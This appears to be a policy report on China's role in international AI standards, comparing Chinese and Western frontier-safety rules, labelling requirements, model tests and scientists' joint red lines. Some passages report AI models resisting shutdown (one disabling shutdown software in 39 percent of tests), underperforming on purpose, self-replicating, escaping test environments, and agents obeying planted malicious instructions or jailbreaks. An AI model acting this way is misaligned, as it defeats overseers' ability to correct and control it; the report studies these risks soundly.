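StandICT.eu's *Geopolitics of ICT Standardisation* (2024) lists AI among the sectors China concentrates on at the ITU, along with 5G, drones and smart cities. Chinese organisations seem to divide international standards work among themselves. At a symposium in Beijing in April 2026, Huawei reported on SC 42, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology on the ITU, and Alibaba on the security and compatibility of AI agents at the IETF, which writes internet protocols.

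China's information technology standards committee plans to use ISO, IEC and the ITU to turn Chinese practices into international standards, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026). In its 2025 Action Plan, China asked the same three bodies to speed up their work, which supported a strategy its engineers were already pursuing.

### ISO/IEC 42001, from draft to national standard

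ISO/IEC 42001 tells an organisation how to set up a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to run its AI work. Its contents, in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, require an organisation to:

- adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities
- assess the risks of its AI and decide how to treat them
- assess how its AI systems could affect people and society
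- keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It "avoids specific guidance on management processes".

The standard could not have originated with China's Global AI Governance Initiative, because the final draft came out on 22 September 2023, almost four weeks before Xi announced the Initiative. Public comments on an earlier draft had closed in Britain on 2 January 2023, according to the AI Standards Hub. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023.

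China began its project to adopt the international standard on 30 December 2022, nearly a year before the international text was finished, according to NDLS's *Artificial intelligence—Management system*, a Chinese standards database entry. *GB/T 45081-2024* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was released and took effect on 28 November 2024. Its foreword describes it as equivalent to the international text, with only a small change to the title, which suggests an identical adoption rather than a modified one. The drafters came from Huawei, Ant Group, Alibaba Cloud and other Chinese organisations, and from the automation company Rockwell. The "GB/T" prefix marks it as a voluntary national standard.

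Other countries did much the same. Australia adopted the identical text in February 2024, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*, and India followed in July. The United States and Singapore also have identical versions. Japan issued its own edition, JIS Q 42001, in August 2025. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved the text unchanged in March 2026, which obliged the national bodies of 34 countries, including Britain, to adopt it by September.

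This meets the strict definition of a shared technical standard because an auditor in Shanghai and one in Chicago can check an organisation against the same clauses. However, the EU did not consider a general management standard enough for its AI Act, and supported a separate one, EN 18286, for providers of high-risk systems.

### What a certificate proves

Companies use ISO/IEC 42001 mainly to show customers and regulators that they manage AI responsibly, often by paying an outside auditor for a certificate. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

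AI Standards Hub's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* describes the rules for certifiers. The rules cover how to "reliably audit the management system" of an organisation that develops or uses AI, rather than the model itself.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no biology test and no score at which a developer must hold a model back. Suppose a developer's model can coach a novice through making a toxin. The developer follows its procedure for assessing such risks, asks the model a dozen easy questions and records the risk as low. An auditor could check that someone did the assessment, that a manager approved it and that the company reviews it every year. A good auditor might also question whether a dozen questions were enough, but without a required test or score, the company could probably keep its certificate.

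The organisation also decides which of its activities the management system covers, so a certificate for a customer service chatbot does not cover a more powerful model in the same company's laboratory.

Certification still has some value for safety. A company that has to name a responsible manager and keep records will find it harder to ignore a known problem, and investigators can use those records after an accident. Certifying the AI systems themselves would go further. SC 42 members began voting in July 2024 on a proposal for guidance on schemes to do this, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25336*. The guidance would be a "high-level framework", so someone would still have to write the tests.

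### Which standards reach frontier risks?

Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. The table covers those most relevant to China and frontier AI.

| Standard | Status | Dangerous-capability tests | Loss of control | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | Published 2023 | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | Published 2023 | No | No | No |
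| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Published 2024, led by China | No | Partly | Not specifically |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568, generative AI risks | In development in December 2025, led by China | No sign of any | Unclear | Unclear |
| Singapore's proposed testing framework | Proposed to SC 42 in 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| GB/T 45288.2, testing of large models | Published 2025, Chinese national standard | No sign of any | No sign of it | No |
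| Evaluation of language model alignment | Chinese guidance, in development in July 2025 | No | Possibly | No |
| GB/Z 185, agent interconnection | Published 2026, Chinese guidance | No | No | Yes, for identity and communication |

The controllability standard comes closest to addressing loss of control. It covers how operators can observe an automated system, change its state and take over from it. This would help an engineer design a reliable off switch for a delivery robot, for example. But the standard is not designed to measure whether a frontier model hides what it is doing or behaves well only when it detects a test.

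The Chinese guidance on agents deals mostly with making them work together. It covers how agents identify themselves, find each other, exchange messages and use software tools. An identity code could help investigators trace an agent that broke into a network, but it wouldn't prevent the break-in. A newer Chinese project on operating systems may be more useful for safety, because it covers the permissions that agents receive, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

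Singapore's proposal is the most promising of the international drafts. InDiplomacy reports that the proposal aims to make AI test results more consistent and comparable, building on Singapore's existing tools for testing language model applications. If SC 42 adopted a common procedure for running and reporting tests, China and the United States would both have had a chance to shape it. Governments could then use the procedure with their own secret questions about weapons. But it isn't clear that Singapore intends this, and most of the tools the proposal builds on are for ordinary commercial products.

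### Labelling AI-generated content

Rules on labelling AI-generated content are a more practical test of whether standards are compatible, because an image can cross borders in seconds. China, the EU and a group of mostly Western companies have each written labelling requirements.

China's labelling Measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a national standard, GB 45438-2025, which is mandatory (voluntary national standards are marked "GB/T"). The Measures and the standard require both a label that people can see or hear and one hidden in the file's metadata. T/ISC 0080—2025, a Chinese industry guideline on complying with rules for large models, cites both documents.

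Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text, but does not prescribe a format. The main industry standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded in 2021. A C2PA file carries a signed record of its creation and edits.

| Field or feature | China, GB 45438-2025 | EU AI Act, Article 50 | C2PA |
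|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Label people can see or hear | Required in most public uses, in Chinese wording | Required for deepfakes and some texts on public affairs | Optional |
| Hidden statement that AI made it | Required, graded as confirmed, possible or suspected | Required, no set format | Available as a standard "source type" |
| Name or code of the AI provider | Required | Not required | Identifies the signer and the software |
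| Number for the individual item | Required | Not required | Included in the record |
| Platform that spread it | Platform adds its name and number | Not required | A later handler can add a signed record |
| Protection against tampering | Optional, in reserved fields | Must be robust as far as technically feasible | Digital signature required |
| Invisible watermark | Encouraged | One acceptable method | Optional |

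One file could probably satisfy China's standard, C2PA and the EU's rules. If a Chinese app generated an image for a customer in France, it could print a bilingual label in the corner, because China's standard requires Chinese characters and a French viewer may not read them. It could write the Chinese fields into the metadata and then add a C2PA record. Many websites strip out metadata when users upload a picture, so an invisible watermark would help meet the EU's robustness requirement. The first draft of the EU's voluntary code on marking, from December 2025, called for several such layers.

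The order in which labels are added matters because C2PA's signature covers a digital fingerprint of the file, and any later change breaks the match. If a Chinese platform then added its own name to the metadata, as the rules require, software that checks C2PA records would report the image as altered. A platform that supported C2PA could avoid this by signing a new record.

Faveri and colleagues distinguish technical interoperability, in which systems can exchange data, from regulatory interoperability, in which rules overlap. Labelling has some technical interoperability but less regulatory interoperability. A company can build one image that meets every requirement, but it still has to read three sets of rules, and no regulator has promised to accept another's label. An image without a provider code, for example, would break China's rule but not the EU's.

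The three systems also developed separately, and none depended on China's Initiative to get started. The European Commission proposed its first version of the labelling duty in 2021. China already required labels on some synthetic content under rules that took effect in January 2023.

### Is China gaining too much influence?

Chinese involvement in AI standards also predates the Initiative. China's 2017 AI development plan used the word "standards" 24 times, and the government set up a national group to coordinate them in 2018. The Initiative may matter more for future standards work. SESEC lists it among four policy documents that guide China's AI standards work, and the industry ministry says its 2024 guidelines implement it. The guidelines target participation in at least 20 international standards by 2026. The Initiative has thus become one of China's official reasons for working in expert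 committees that already existed.

Some Western observers have worried about this involvement from the beginning. In 2018 DigiChina warned that Chinese success could tilt AI standards towards government-driven technical organisations and weaken independent civil society groups. The concern is also commercial, because a company whose patented technology becomes part of a standard can collect royalties from competitors. The StandICT.eu slides add a worry about lock-in, in which countries come to depend on whoever designed their systems.

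The most concrete example of shared standards comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition, and that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. Even a voluntary standard for storing facial data can influence what police forces buy.

The main reply is that consensus rules limit any one country's influence. China needs many other countries' votes in SC 42, and it can't dictate a text even in the working groups it chairs. The ISO/IEC (2026) directives also allow a committee to cap the number of experts from each country, so a committee could stop China from outnumbering the others. Outside groups such as Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation can comment on SC 42's drafts, though they cannot vote. China has also met resistance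 at the ITU, where Huawei and its partners proposed a redesign of basic internet protocols, known as "New IP", in 2019 and failed to win enough support.

These rules are better at stopping a bad standard than at balancing the agenda. A country that sends 100 experts can propose more projects and write more first drafts than one that sends three, and smaller delegations have to spend their time responding. But China seems to have had fairly modest influence in SC 42 so far. It has led about one standard in eight, mostly on technical subjects where its companies have obvious expertise.

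The voting rules protect other countries only inside the committees. Chinese national standards can still spread without an international ballot, through exports, buyers' requirements or perhaps WAICO. SESEC warns foreign companies to take even China's non-binding guidance seriously, since it can later become a formal standard and then a condition for selling in China. A foreign developer could end up following a Chinese agent standard to sell in China, even if SC 42 never votes on it.

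## Are Chinese and Western safety rules for frontier AI converging?

Chinese and Western texts on frontier AI increasingly name the same dangers, including help with biological weapons, automated hacking and loss of control. They differ much more on what developers must do about them. In China, a chatbot needs official approval before the public can use it, but the tests mostly cover content. In the EU and California, the largest developers must plan for catastrophic risks, but they largely choose their own tests and limits.

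### What China requires and what it only recommends

China's main binding rule is the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company must register its model and pass a security assessment before it offers the public a service that could sway public opinion. The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values" and doesn't discriminate. A voluntary national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654, details these requirements. It covers 31 risks, in areas such as content, discrimination and individual rights, and sets numerical criteria for passing.

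The standard does not include tests for dangerous capabilities. In a February 2024 draft, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, had told providers to pay attention to models that might replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. A chatbot could fail the tests that providers now run because of its answers about Taiwan, but the tests don't check whether it could help a novice grow a pathogen.

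The catastrophic risks appear instead in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and binds nobody. The committee has published a version every September since 2024:

- **Version 1.0** dealt mainly with flaws in the technology and risks from its use. TC260 wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).
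- **Version 2.0** went further on weapons, open models and loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that it recommends keeping sensitive weapons material out of training data and building "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.
- **Version 3.0** concentrates on AI agents. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee describes models that refused to shut down, did worse on purpose in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. A commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews adds that this version has five grades of risk and recommends giving each agent an identity, as few permissions as possible and a human approver for risky operations.

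In January 2025 TC260 also released a draft "AI Safety Standards System", which sets out the existing and future standards needed to put the first framework into practice. TC260 has since finished some of these standards, including those on labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would.

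That may already be happening with agents. A Chinese government policy from May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

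### What companies have promised

Sixteen companies made eight commitments on frontier safety at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to assess severe risks before release and to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Three of the twenty companies were Chinese: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI.

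Each company also promised to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates models, lists the twelve developers with published frameworks. Most are American, but the list also includes companies from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

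Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024 under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues mention no threshold and no promise to hold back a dangerous model, which makes these commitments weaker than the Seoul commitments. The China AI Safety and Development Association oversaw an update in July 2025, when signatories agreed to look harder at misuse in "frontier fields" and five new companies joined.

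The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western company's framework, also came out that month. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote it as a model for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" (early warnings) and "red lines" (unacceptable risk) for dangers such as hacking, biological threats and loss of control. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add safeguards and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

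Western frameworks similarly commit developers to given safeguards when a model reaches a given capability. OpenAI, for example, has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. But these commitments are not always firm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Under xAI's framework, the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Some of the convergence may therefore come from Western developers loosening their commitments.

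### The rules side by side

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding than any of these promises. Signing is voluntary, but developers of models with "systemic risk" who don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework before putting a model on the market. They define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They also estimate when their models will pass the highest tier, so that authorities can prepare.

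| | Chinese government rules and guidance | Chinese voluntary texts | Seoul commitments | EU code | Western company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Content, bias and rights in the tests; weapons and loss of control in guidance | Misuse in general; hacking, biology and loss of control in the Shanghai framework | Severe risks, chosen by each company | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation | Mostly weapons, hacking and AI that speeds up AI research |
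| Tests before release | Required for public services | Promised; the Shanghai framework names benchmarks | Promised | Required of signatories | Promised, using each company's own tests |
| Thresholds that trigger action | Pass marks for content, none for dangerous capabilities | Yellow and red lines in the Shanghai framework | Each company sets its own | Each company defines its tiers | Each company sets its own |
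| Outside review | Regulators assess services before launch | No common requirement | Where appropriate | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Varies; some companies notify governments |
| Incident reporting | Binding duties, with severity levels in guidance | A promise to manage and fix problems | No deadline | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches | No common deadline |
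| Penalties | Regulators can order changes or suspend a service | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | None in the frameworks themselves |

California and New York have turned part of the Western approach into law. Both states require large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and fines developers up to $1 million. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

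The rules also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whereas China's assessment depends on whether the public can use the service. A very capable model that a Chinese company used only in-house would not need the assessment. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's World Internet Conference report defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for computing power.

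The same term can also mean different things in Chinese and Western rules. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS, found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese-language literature. Its general definition covers both a machine that no longer works as intended and people who can no longer manage it. A faulty delivery robot would fit the first meaning, but a Western developer's framework would probably not cover it.

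### Biological misuse under two frameworks

One red line in the Shanghai framework is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework's recommended tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone develop weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills such as planning laboratory protocols. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested had reached the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

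Anthropic's May 2025 policy has a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI test models with questions too, but they also run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only other tools. In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, so it added protections against jailbreaks and theft of the model.

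The two frameworks describe nearly the same danger, but their tests could give conflicting results for the same model. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which puts it in the yellow zone. In an uplift study, novices using the model score 30 out of 100 on a planning task, compared with 28 for novices using a search engine. The first result suggests that the model has a dangerous amount of knowledge, while the second suggests that it adds little to what novices could already find. Another model might do badly on the multiple-choice questions but coach a beginner through a failed experiment very well.

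The responses could also differ, even if two developers make the same promise to "add safeguards" at a threshold. Anthropic can watch how people use its model and block suspicious requests. A Chinese developer that releases a model's weights would have much less control, because it can't do this for copies running on other people's computers. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't update every copy.

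### How much do Chinese developers publish?

Chinese developers have published few safety results that outsiders can match to a particular model. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies from 2021 to 15 September 2026. It found such results for 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had them by launch, according to the Reuters report *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

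The 3.6 percent figure probably makes the practice look worse than it is. SemiAnalysis counted every size and version separately and did not apply a flagship model's results to its smaller versions, according to Arab48. Some of the releases also date from before ChatGPT, when few companies anywhere published such tests. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers and warned that a missing result doesn't prove no test was run. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results. The finding about frontier models is more informative, because leading American companies have published such tests for some of their major releases.

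An earlier survey by Concordia AI supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report that only three of the thirteen Chinese developers in the survey had published results of risk evaluations.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In December 2025 no company scored above the C range, and all three Chinese companies got some form of D. But the reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting for giving its companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some measures, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) failed three companies, xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

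There are some signs of change. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, August 2026) described Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and its large investment in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It ranked these among the most significant frontier safety steps by any Chinese developer. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was curbing their use for offensive hacking.

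Chinese organisations also test Chinese models. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology evaluated fifteen code-writing models and rated two as high risk. Its concerns included how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Telling the model explicitly to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

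### Tests of Chinese and American models

The best-known direct comparisons come from the American government. In autumn 2025 the American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also twelve times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted to divert them from their task.

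TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* notes that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. That might explain some of the gap, although one of the American models, gpt-oss, was also open. The political context also matters. The Trump administration had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The report also claimed that DeepSeek costs more to use, but Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out that this claim rested on comparing DeepSeek's large V3.1 model with the much smaller GPT-5-mini.

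CAISI and the British AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two tests:

| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
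| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company, average | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

In these tests, the American models were much better at hacking, but the institutes had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions. Kimi K3 was less capable, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with an attack. Someone without access to the strongest American models might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese one.

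A private test in May 2026 had more mixed results. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130 percent more vulnerabilities. But Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the fewest vulnerabilities of all five. Booz Allen called the findings a snapshot from a single experiment and found no proof that anyone had inserted flaws deliberately.

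Chinese officials do not appear to have published a detailed rebuttal of the American figures. They mostly object to how American companies and the US government approach safety in general. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 complains that the makers of closed models design the safety mechanisms alone, under opaque rules that outsiders can hardly audit. It also lists export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. Several people interviewed for the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* argued that American limits on computing power can undermine safety.

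Chinese developers also argue that defenders benefit from models they can inspect and modify, and there is at least one good example of this. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more restricted American models proved less useful, The Standard reported. This is a reasonable defence of open models, but it doesn't address the finding that they are easy to jailbreak.

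### Why are the rules similar?

Shared research is probably the main reason. Developers in both countries read the same papers and can run the same public tests, and the Shanghai framework recommends benchmarks written largely by American researchers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that presenters at a research event in China named METR, the British institute and several other Western groups as inspiration. Chinese and Western researchers have also seen the same failures. TC260's examples of models that resist shutdown or cheat in tests closely resemble results that Western laboratories had already published.

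There has also been some deliberate borrowing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology said its 2024 report on managing AI risk drew widely on the experience of other economies and of industry. Chinese regulators kept their own priorities, though. Political content still comes first in the binding rules, and the framework includes concerns such as people seeing a narrower range of content online.

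The official Chinese account gives diplomacy more credit. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says TC260 issued the first two versions to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, and both came with an official English translation. An expert quoted by China Daily said version 2.0 brought China further into line with international norms. But Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is domestic. TC260 released version 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and the framework's clearest effect has been on standards at home. The Initiative may have helped prompt the Chinese framework, but it cannot explain the similar Western policies, because Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, a month before the Initiative.

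Trade seems to have contributed least to convergence so far. Chinese companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU have a reason to follow its rules, but none was among the first signatories of its code of practice in August 2025. Trade between China and the United States provides even less incentive, since no American frontier model has the approval it needs to operate legally in China, and some American agencies ban Chinese models from their systems.

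### Why similar rules are not yet a shared standard

Two laboratories can both follow a rule to "test for cyber misuse before release" and get different results. In the simulated company attack, the American and British testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens (units of text a model processes) each, and it completed the whole attack once. A laboratory that allowed three attempts with 10 million tokens each might have seen no success and reported in good faith that the model couldn't do it. A shared standard would have to specify settings such as the number of attempts and the token limit.

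Without that agreement, regulators have no good reason to accept each other's results. A Chinese regulator can't tell whether an American company's "low risk" would count as low in China, so the company still has to go through the Chinese assessment. A Chinese company that has passed its 31 content tests faces the same problem in Europe, because the European Commission can learn almost nothing about biological weapons risk from those tests.

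Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new Chinese group on AI safety standards. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he called for exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China. His vice-chairs come from organisations close to the regulators and the police, whose support would probably be necessary for mutual recognition. Singapore would be an easier first partner than the United States because it has already done testing work with a Chinese institute.

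## What have scientists from China and other countries agreed on?

Scientists from China and Western countries have agreed on more than their governments have. Since 2023 they have jointly called for limits on AI systems that copy themselves, deceive their makers or help people design weapons of mass destruction. They have also published two shared research agendas. None of these texts is binding, and few describe a test that a laboratory could run.

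Many of these agreements came out of unofficial dialogues, often called Track II. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines these as talks between non-state actors from different countries to build relationships and solve problems. In such talks, a professor can suggest a limit on AI, hear the objections and report back without either government having conceded anything. An official who suggested the same limit might look weak if the other side refused, or be held to it if the other side agreed.

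Participants are often close to their governments, particularly in China, but their signatures do not commit those governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister, is a regular signatory. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is tied to the industry ministry, signed a statement in 2025. Singaporean officials have also taken part.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

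The best-known series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first one: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series is supported by the Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI developers.

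| Meeting | Signatories included | Most concrete proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | The four founders, Zeng Yi and an OECD official | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Former Irish president Mary Robinson and researchers from Anthropic and Zhipu | A "safety case" before release of the most capable models |
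| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun and the two CAICT staff | Red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards |
| London, April 2026 | The four founders | A "legal compact" on testing and delaying models that are very good at hacking |

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the Ditchley meeting to 18–20 October 2023. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on the 18th, so neither can have prompted the other. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces the Ditchley statement, which did not define the red lines. The Beijing meeting defined them five months later.

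In Venice, the scientists turned to how a developer could show that its model was safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may be getting close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists, for independent auditors to check. The statement also calls on states to work towards mutual recognition of one another's safety frameworks, and China's Action Plan mentioned platforms for mutual recognition ten months later.

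The Shanghai statement was about deception by AI systems. Earlier statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future danger, but Concordia AI noted that this one described some systems as already able and inclined to undermine their developers' safety controls.

In London the focus moved to criminals and terrorists. The signatories predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to the text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Rival governments may find this problem easier to discuss, since neither wants such groups to have these tools. The requests were also more specific than before, and included mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and filtering dangerous biology out of open models' training data.

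The Chinese signatories arguably gave up the most in London. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the statement says that delaying release is particularly important for such models because developers can't take them back. The two language versions also differ slightly, with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake in the English text and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

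### How exact are the red lines?

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should:

- have the ability to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people have explicitly approved this and are helping
- take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence"
- substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
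- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

Of the five lines, the limit on self-copying is the easiest to test. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that a Meta model had made a working copy of itself in 50 percent of trials and an Alibaba model in 90 percent. Pan later signed the Shanghai statement. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves. A developer could argue that the instruction counted as human approval, while a regulator could reply that the models made the copies without human assistance. Even this line, the clearest of the five, needs a more careful definition before two laboratories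 could apply it in the same way.

The other lines are harder to apply. No numerical threshold defines "substantially", so one laboratory might set the limit for weapons help at a 10 percent improvement in novices' scores and another at 100 percent. Deception is also hard to test for, because a model that can mislead its testers may do so during the test.

Under the statement's proposals, developers would have to demonstrate that their models will not cross the lines, and governments would register models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would need to pass an international audit of their rules to keep access to global markets. This would bind states more tightly than anything China has proposed, and it would be hard to reconcile with China's emphasis on sovereignty.

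### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a list of research problems. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the first edition in Singapore on 26 April 2025. Participants came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government safety institutes. All contributed "in their individual capacities".

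A planning committee of eight, two from Tsinghua, drafted the text from existing research agendas, most of them Western. Participants commented in person and in writing, and the committee revised the draft over several rounds to keep what most participants accepted. There is no sign of a vote or a ranking. This method is good for finding common ground, but it probably also favours topics broad enough that nobody objects.

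The authors argue that rivals can cooperate on some safety work without weakening their competitive position much, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share information about aviation safety. They suggest cooperating on ways to verify claims about AI, standards for managing risk, evaluations, and thresholds for unacceptable risk.

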